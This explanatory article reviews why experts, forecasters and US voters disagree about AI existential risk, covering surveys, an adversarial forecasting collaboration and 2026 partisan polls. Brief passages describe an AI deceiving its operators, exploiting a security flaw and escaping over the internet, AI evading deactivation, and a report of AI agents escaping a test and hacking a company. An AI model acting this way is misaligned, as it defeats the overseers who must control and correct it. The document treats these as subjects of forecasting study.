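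In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), specialists in AI research and policy underestimated their own group's median answer to a question about the timing of digital minds, meaning computers that have experiences. Their average guess was 32%, but the true median was 50%. Specialists in philosophy and the sciences guessed their own group's median almost exactly.

Misjudging what each camp believes could create factions. When Macy and colleagues told people which party was more likely to agree with a statement, many adjusted their own answers to fit. Researchers who try to stay in line with their camp, but judge its views by its most outspoken members, may move towards a position that few of them held at first. Those who overestimate how extreme the other camp is may also avoid its members, and so miss the chance to find out that they were wrong.

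Misjudgment also complicates the expert panel's forecasts, because some questions are about what the panellists will say. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which is a forecast about colleagues as well as about AI. After a critic pointed out the difference, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded another result. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI has followed a scenario of rapid progress, which is not the same as a 23% chance that it will have done so.

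### Reasons given on a podcast

Surveys seldom record why people believe what they do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people give, using interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The interviews are with scientists, technologists and other public figures, and usually last two or three hours.

Language models summarized what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries into chains of reasoning, each made up of a conclusion and the premises that support it. Two models did this separately, and a third compared their versions and produced the final one. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. For 76% of the conclusions, they also supplied premises that the guest had left unstated.

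This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic about existential risk and 106 were pessimistic. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 without the 40 in which both came from the same person. The models classified 82% of these pairs as contradictory. They then searched for the conflicting premises and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

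For example, LeCun thinks companies can manage the risks of AI by adding safeguards step by step, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The models found seven disagreements between them, but four depend on a fifth, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up. The other two are separate disagreements about whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people's past success in countering new dangers is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable.

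| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk, although they were only 39% of the premises. Values were the root in about one case in nine. The method can find disputes over values, since values made up about 30% of the roots in the debate over whether AI companions are good for people.

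Koçak and colleagues stress that they analysed the reasons people expressed, which need not be the ones that led to their opinions. They make no claim about why people argue as they do. A guest who took his view of AI from his friends would still defend it on air with forecasts and mechanisms, because his friends' agreement would be a weak argument. In Cohen's research, party endorsements changed what students assumed a welfare programme would do. If loyalty works the same way among AI experts, it too will appear as disagreement about causes. The study therefore identifies what people say they disagree about, but it doesn't show whether faction or evidence produced the disagreement, or that more evidence would settle it.

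Koçak and colleagues sorted conclusions by their attitude to existential risk, so their two sides were not camps either. A guest who thought that AI's real dangers were bias, fraud and inequality counted as an optimist, along with those who thought superintelligence would save humanity. The same pairing of ethics researchers with accelerationists makes the three-sided debate so confusing. The choice of podcast probably matters too, because Fridman has a technical background and asks his guests how things work. Two doctoral students accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 chains they checked, but this tested how well the models had extracted the arguments, not how well they had classified the disagreements.

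Guests' professions predicted their conclusions. Across all the AI topics they discussed, industry leaders had about a third of the odds that academics had of reaching a pessimistic conclusion rather than an optimistic one, after adjusting for topic, gender and date. Financial interest could explain this, but so could optimists being more likely to start AI companies. Within a given topic, optimists and pessimists used much the same mixture of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values, so there is no sign that one side relied on values and the other on facts.

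### Accelerationists

None of these surveys reports results for accelerationists as a group. The closest figure is from Field, where respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AI off. But many of them had probably never heard of e/acc, and people who want AGI soon don't necessarily think restraint is the greater danger.

Koçak and colleagues compared what Andreessen, a prominent accelerationist, and Yudkowsky said in separate episodes and found two root disagreements. Andreessen argued that the claim that AI might destroy humanity isn't science because nobody can test it. Yudkowsky described a specific sequence of events in which an AI system deceives its operators, finds a security flaw and escapes over the internet. Andreessen also thought the scenario contradicted itself because it requires a machine clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough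 to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky's account contains no such machine, since his AI system knows what it is doing and conceals it.

The argument over AI risk is partly about what counts as evidence, so it is harder to settle than a dispute over a forecast. If Andreessen rejects any claim he can't test in advance, a laboratory result showing that a model tried to escape might change his mind only if he accepted the experiment as a test. Other accelerationists may not reason as he does. To find out, a survey would need to ask people which camp they identify with as well as what they believe, and recruit enough people from each camp to compare them.

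## Have the two sides moved when faced with argument and new evidence?

Surveys record what people believe at one moment, so they can't show whether a good argument or a surprising result would change anyone's mind. A short reading on AI risk hardly changed views in Field's survey, but the Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried much longer exchanges. In the first, a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

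Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as good Bayesians. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because a forecast for 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment. They note that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also make unremarkable forecasts for the next few years. The language researchers surveyed in 2022 misjudged their colleagues' views too.

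Some readers of the results had a simpler explanation, which was that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, or had never met anyone who could make it well. The institute designed its second attempt partly to test this.

### Eight weeks of discussion

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that ran in April and May 2023. The collaboration included 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 participants concerned about AI risk (AI safety researchers or generalist researchers familiar with AI). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

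The sceptics read background material on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

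The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept humanity's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
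| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

(One more sceptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.)

The sceptics' forecasts showed no clear movement, as their median rose slightly while their mean fell. The concerned group did move, but the discussions were not the main reason. Of the six who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought an AI takeover more likely to stop short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. People who were only defending their camp's position would have had little reason to lower their forecasts in response to news.

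The groups were still more than a hundredfold apart. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations:

- The two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough, or didn't understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They had different worldviews, which affected much more than their opinions about AI.

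### Each side knew the other's case

In a survey at the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side. For their own side, the sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is extremely hard, and that theoretical arguments shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned participants listed nearly the same arguments for the sceptics' side. The sceptics could also explain the concerned side's arguments that progress had been faster than predicted, that commercial incentives make laboratories careless, and that it is technically hard to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

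Relations between the two groups were mostly good. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. Moderators had to step in a few times when a discussion became combative, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. It is weaker evidence against loyalty, because a person can repeat an argument perfectly and still give it too little weight. Lena trusted a laboratory's test less because she disliked its result, but she could have summarized the test as well as anyone.

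### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. A shocking event can be a poor crux, because people may be almost certain it won't happen. The institute therefore scored each question by its "value of information", which is how far the answer would change a person's belief, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is.

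Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary participant, Alice. She thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it can, she would raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 28%.

1. Find her estimate if the answer is no. Her two possible future estimates must average out to her present one, so it is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

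2. Measure each change of mind. If p is her present estimate and q the new one, the size of the change is q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), using logarithms to base 10. A rise to 28% scores 0.00797, and a fall to 15.7% scores 0.00267.

3. Weight the changes by their probabilities. This gives 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

4. Compare the result with the best possible question, which is whether the catastrophe will happen. By the same formula, a certain answer to that question would be worth 0.217 to Alice. Her crux is worth about 2% of that.

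Two per cent of the maximum was a good score for a single question. Each participant's own best question scored a median of about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. Several popular topics scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI models before release.

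The institute also looked for questions that would bring the two sides closer together. The best one was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate on its own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The pair of participants with the median score on this question, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, gave these forecasts:

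| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities. They concluded that learning the answer should shrink the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%. They measured the 5% on a logarithmic scale; a plain weighted average of the last two gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. Most of the narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried if testers found nothing.

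A number as small as 1.2 points was almost inevitable, since on the standard Bayesian view people can't predict which way evidence will move them, so it isn't a good measure of stubbornness. Yael gives the alarming result a 31.5% chance. Weighted by that probability, the two possible gaps between her and Blake average 22.7 points, so by her reckoning the answer won't bring them any closer on average. The expected narrowing appears only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than she does. The sceptics faced a similar limit, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate above 1%.

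The testers' actual findings could change estimates far more than the average effect suggests. If testers did find the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But people would have to agree on what the testers had found. One sceptic pointed out that the abilities might exist in a "very weak" form, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong thought one criterion was much harder than the others for the largest models to meet.

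On some questions, people on the same side disagreed about which way the evidence would point. Five of the concerned participants thought a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would make catastrophe more likely, and six thought it would make catastrophe less likely. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign of how powerful AI had become. If the participants had taken their opinions from their camp, they would probably have agreed on this question, because explosive growth is a standard topic in AI safety.

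### Whose change of mind would count?

For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned participants' median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction at 5% or more.

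Neither side gave the other's authorities as much weight as its own. For the median concerned participant, a change of mind among superforecasters was worth 0.4% as much as the best possible question, compared with 2.4% for a change of mind among safety researchers. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said they would not be swayed if those researchers changed their minds. One said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

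Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers as a source of information than following a group cue. If people whose reasoning you trust all change their minds, they have probably seen something new. Safety researchers, for example, would be among the first to know if someone had made AI much easier to control. Distrust may also explain less of the sceptics' indifference than it seems to. A researcher who cut his estimate from 20% to 10% would still put the risk a hundred times higher than the median sceptic does, so the sceptic would have little reason to follow him.

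O'Connor and Weatherall's simulated scientists behaved in much the same way, even though they had no loyalties. The institute could have separated deference from information by asking participants how they would respond if their peers changed their minds after rereading the old arguments, with no new evidence. Anyone who would still change their view a lot is relying more on the group's judgment than on its evidence.

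### Agreement about the next thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. The institute grouped together several bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the human population, or makes people so miserable that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
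| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(These are medians, so they need not add up to 100%.)

The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome at about 30% and the concerned group at 40%. They also agreed that AI will probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100, with sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They differed over how long AI would then take to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450, while three sceptics said it would never happen.

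Part of this agreement comes from counting milder disasters, and nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. The groups were also still far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 1% and the other group put it at 32%. But the sceptics weren't denying that AI is dangerous, and one of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

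Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

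Differences like these are large enough to explain the gap without factional loyalty. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong. Someone who gives each step a 25% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, will put the total at 0.1%, while someone who gives each step 72% will put it at 19%. Both could be reasonable about each step, but the differences multiply. Loyalty could still have played a part, since people may learn from their colleagues how far to trust a theoretical argument. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of what people believed came from explicit arguments, worldviews or motives unrelated to the truth.

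### Who took part

How the institute chose participants limits what the study can show about factions. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for the study. The funder's staff and others in the effective altruism community recommended people for the concerned group, who therefore probably share friends, reading and perhaps employers. The sceptics qualified partly because they had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament, where months of argument had failed to shift the superforecasters' views. Both groups were unlikely to change their minds, so the study probably underestimates how persuadable an ordinary AI researcher is.

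Most of the sceptics were generalists known for accurate forecasts. The institute did not select them as accelerationists or AI ethics researchers, so they were not a rival camp either. Evidently, two groups can disagree this much about AI risk without hostility between camps, since at most one of these groups belonged to an AI camp. Loyalty could still have influenced the concerned group.

Small changes of mind are also common in adversarial collaborations on less heated subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of 29 scholars who had completed such a collaboration, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

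### An audience new to the arguments

People who know a subject less well may be easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

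Of the roughly 180 people who attended the event, 89 completed matching surveys before and after it. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
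|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' fall comes from only two people and could easily be chance. The overall pattern is clearer. Familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with estimates before the talk, so the pattern isn't explained by those who knew the arguments already being more worried. It is most likely because people who had heard the case before had already taken it into account. That would also help explain why the forecasters moved so little in eight weeks, since many of them had spent months on the subject the year before.

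The study is weak evidence that the change was towards the truth, or that it lasted. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, there was no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again weeks later. Newcomers may also have been more inclined to give the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, whereas the median AI researcher answering a similar question in 2023 said 5%.

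### Forecasts that have come due

Since 2022, AI progress has supplied more new evidence than any debate. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| What AI achieved | Probability, domain experts | Probability, superforecasters |
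|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The other results make it doubtful that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters and so deserve more trust about extinction. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have expected more change than the superforecasters in general, which would explain why they were more accurate on AI but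 less accurate on hydrogen.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. People's accuracy was also not clearly related to how much existential risk they predicted. A good record on the near future is therefore not yet a reason to believe one person's estimate for 2100 over another's.

Progress has since accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. By Todd's estimate, what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

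The biggest surprise was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

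Todd has long written for the effective altruism movement, where many people expected rapid progress, so the overall verdict favors his side. But he reports his own wrong forecasts in detail, and most of them erred in the same direction as everyone else's. He also notes that caution was right about employment and economic output. Most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on either by now, and there hasn't been one.

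### Who has changed their mind?

Someone who underestimated AI in 2023 and still thinks the risk of extinction is tiny may be ignoring the evidence, or he may have said beforehand that such progress would barely change his estimate. Participants in the adversarial collaboration forecast whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%. If it happened, the sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned participant would put it at 20% instead of 23.75%. If the results of 2026 meet that question's criteria, a sceptic whose estimate has barely changed since is responding as he said he would.

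Some sceptics argued in 2023 that AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs before it could threaten anyone, or that 2100 was too soon for dangerous systems. Rapid progress since then, using methods descended from those of 2023, should make them less sure of that, even if they still think it would be very hard to kill everyone. Because the participants are anonymous, outsiders can't check whether they have reconsidered.

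Some people in the safety camp who argue under their own names have published checks of their own forecasts. By the end of 2025 Todd had identified two mistakes that made his forecasts too slow, and the forecasts he made afterwards were more accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI grows from an automated programmer into a superintelligence during 2027. They had included specific predictions so that people could test it. In February 2026 they found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which by simple extrapolation would delay that transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%.

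These are real revisions, made by standards the forecasters had set in advance. Two of their findings, slower progress than in the scenario and a later date, were also unwelcome to anyone who wanted the warning to look urgent. But the revisions concern the speed of AI progress, while the safety camp and the accelerationists are divided over whether AI is dangerous.

Some forecasts by critics of AI have failed. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make advances of this kind in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. That phrase implies a probability close to zero, so Marcus has good reason to rethink how far present methods can go in mathematics, though not necessarily elsewhere. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines the record of Zitron, a well-known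 critic of the industry, who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, although the growth of its business is weak evidence about what AI can do. Only what critics say after a forecast fails can show whether they refuse to learn from it.

Opponents may use an admission of error to claim more than the person admitted. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Geoffrey Hinton has admitted that his predictions about AI and jobs were wrong. His willingness to correct himself counts in his favour as a forecaster. The error is a reason to doubt his other predictions about how quickly AI will affect society, but admitting it is not a retreat from his warning about extinction.

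None of these people is an AI ethics researcher or a self-described accelerationist, so the cases can't show which camp changes its mind most readily. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 also challenges some camps more than others. Both the safety camp and the accelerationists expected fast progress, so neither had to change its views. The progress does challenge those in the ethics camp who doubted that present methods would get far, although their case about discrimination, surveillance and corporate power never depended on that doubt. Accelerationists would face a comparable challenge if AI systems began to escape human control, but only those who had said beforehand what they would count as an escape could be proved wrong.

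## Are views on AI risk dividing along party lines?

Most voters belong to none of the AI camps, but in the United States most lean towards a party. Party leaders can sway them on unfamiliar subjects, and in 2026 AI became an issue in the campaign for the November midterms.

Americans in both parties were worried about how fast AI was developing, though Democrats were more worried than Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly.

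Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63% of respondents to Politico's poll the same month saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of countries such as China. Two people who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about slowing down because one of them is more afraid of China.

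Other polls that mentioned the competition got different results. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Yet 69% of the same respondents also thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Many people evidently want both, so polls will find less conflict when respondents can support both than when they have to choose.

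### Danger, action and trust

Polls on "AI risk" cover three different questions: whether AI is dangerous, whether the government should act, and whom to trust to do it. Party affiliation could affect answers to one of these questions and have little effect on answers to the others.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked people in July how risky AI was for society, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked in September how serious the risks were. Two polls asked about government action, one by CNN, reported in The Yeshiva World's *CNN Poll Finds Americans Deeply Wary Of AI, Want More Federal Oversight* (2026), and one by Reuters/Ipsos in October, reported in International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the October poll,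 adds party figures on data centres. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether people put safety or innovation first and what they thought of the president's AI policy.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Wisconsin | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
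| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| The government has not done enough to regulate AI | CNN | 85% | 63% | 22 |
| The government should limit data centres | Reuters/Ipsos | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI* | 86% | 18% | 68 |

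In one poll, almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans said AI is at least somewhat risky, but in another, far more Democrats than Republicans said the risks are very serious. Both results can be right if Republicans worry less intensely. The polls were also taken two months apart, in a summer when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, so some of the partisan difference may be new.

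These gaps are modest by American standards. On the AP-NORC question, the correlation between party and answer is about 0.23 if the two parties are equal in size, so party accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. By comparison, a 2022 Pew survey found that 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans considered climate change a major threat to the country, a gap of 55 points. A gap also doesn't show that anyone is following a party. Republicans are more sceptical of regulation in general, and someone who distrusts all federal agencies doesn't need a cue from their party to distrust a new one for AI.

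Limits on data centres divide the parties more than regulation does, and they are the policy closest to an old dispute over the environment. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, compared concern about several industries' effects on the environment in 2025. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

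Opinions of Trump's AI policy look like the exception, but many Republicans are still undecided. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of the way he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his handling of AI and 10% were unsure. The undecided Republicans are the most likely to shift if the party's leaders agree on a position.

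### Which party do people trust?

Polls on which party would handle AI better give different results depending on whether people can answer "neither". Fox News (2026) reports an April poll in which 51% of voters picked the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, with 84% of Republicans choosing their own party. In the AP-NORC poll, which offered the option of neither, 39% took it, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

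Polls in September gave conflicting results on which party voters prefer on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in the New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage, and in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) independents sided with the Democrats on AI. If voters firmly associated concern about AI with one party, the polls would probably agree on which one. When respondents have to choose between the parties, their answers may mostly reflect which party they like overall.

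### Have the gaps grown?

The best series asks whether AI is developing too fast. YouGov put the question, in slightly different words, three times between May and July.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The changes in the party gap across YouGov (2026)'s own polls could be due to chance. If each poll includes 500 people from each party, and about 70% of them say AI is moving too fast, then before accounting for weighting, the margin of error is about 6 points on the gap and about 8 points on the change in the gap between two polls. A change from 5 points to 12 is within that 8-point margin.

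The jump to 22 points is too big for that explanation, but it coincides with a change of pollster. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, while YouGov uses volunteers, and the two may classify independents who lean towards a party differently. The answer options also matter, so the fairest comparison is probably with the poll of 9–11 May, since neither YouGov (2026) nor AP-NORC reports a "not sure" share. Between those two polls, the figure for Democrats barely changed and the figure for Republicans fell by 14 points. This suggests that a partisan split may be beginning, but a second AP-NORC poll is needed to confirm it.

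National totals can't show whether views on AI risk are dividing along party lines, because a total can stay steady while Republicans and Democrats move in opposite directions. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% gave that answer in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in September.

Trust in the parties on AI has hardly changed. In an NBC News poll from early March, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19% chose Democrats, 33% said neither was good at it, and 24% saw no difference. Seven months later, AP-NORC found 21% for Republicans and 23% for Democrats. If AI were becoming a normal party issue, more people should have chosen a party by then. The polls are only roughly comparable, though, because NBC asked registered voters and AP-NORC asked all adults.

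Gallup (2026) reports that Republicans are still the most trusting group on AI, but that their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, more than any other group's. This goes against a simple story in which Democrats become alarmed and Republicans relax. The gap between the parties can still widen as Republicans become more worried, if Democrats become worried faster. Republicans grew more sceptical about climate change, by contrast, as that issue divided the parties.

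### What voters hear from their leaders

Trump gives Republicans their most prominent cue on AI. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that he resists a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. He has also started to present AI as a contest between the parties. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* quotes a post in which he called data centres "LIQUID GOLD" and warned that the "Radical Left Dumocrats" would lose them to China. But in late September he announced a deal in which AI companies volunteered to accept outside safety assessments. The deal includes no new federal rules and states no penalty for breaking it. A loyal Republican could conclude from this either that AI needs safeguards or that the president has dealt with the problem.

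The American Conservative divides the American right into three groups. Sceptics, including Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis, worry about jobs, children and the power of technology companies. Many of them are religious or populist. Techno-optimists such as Andreessen and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, want to build as quickly as possible and beat China. They are the smallest group but had the most influence in the administration. Most elected Republicans are between the two. They favour business and usually side with the optimists, but will make minor concessions on unpopular things such as data centres. The article describes them as the easiest to persuade, so they may decide which position the party signals to its voters.

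Republican voters are closer to the sceptics on regulation. In Politico's *Poll* (May 2026), only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four wanted strict rules or broad principles for companies. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said that Trump's administration wasn't taking the risks seriously enough.

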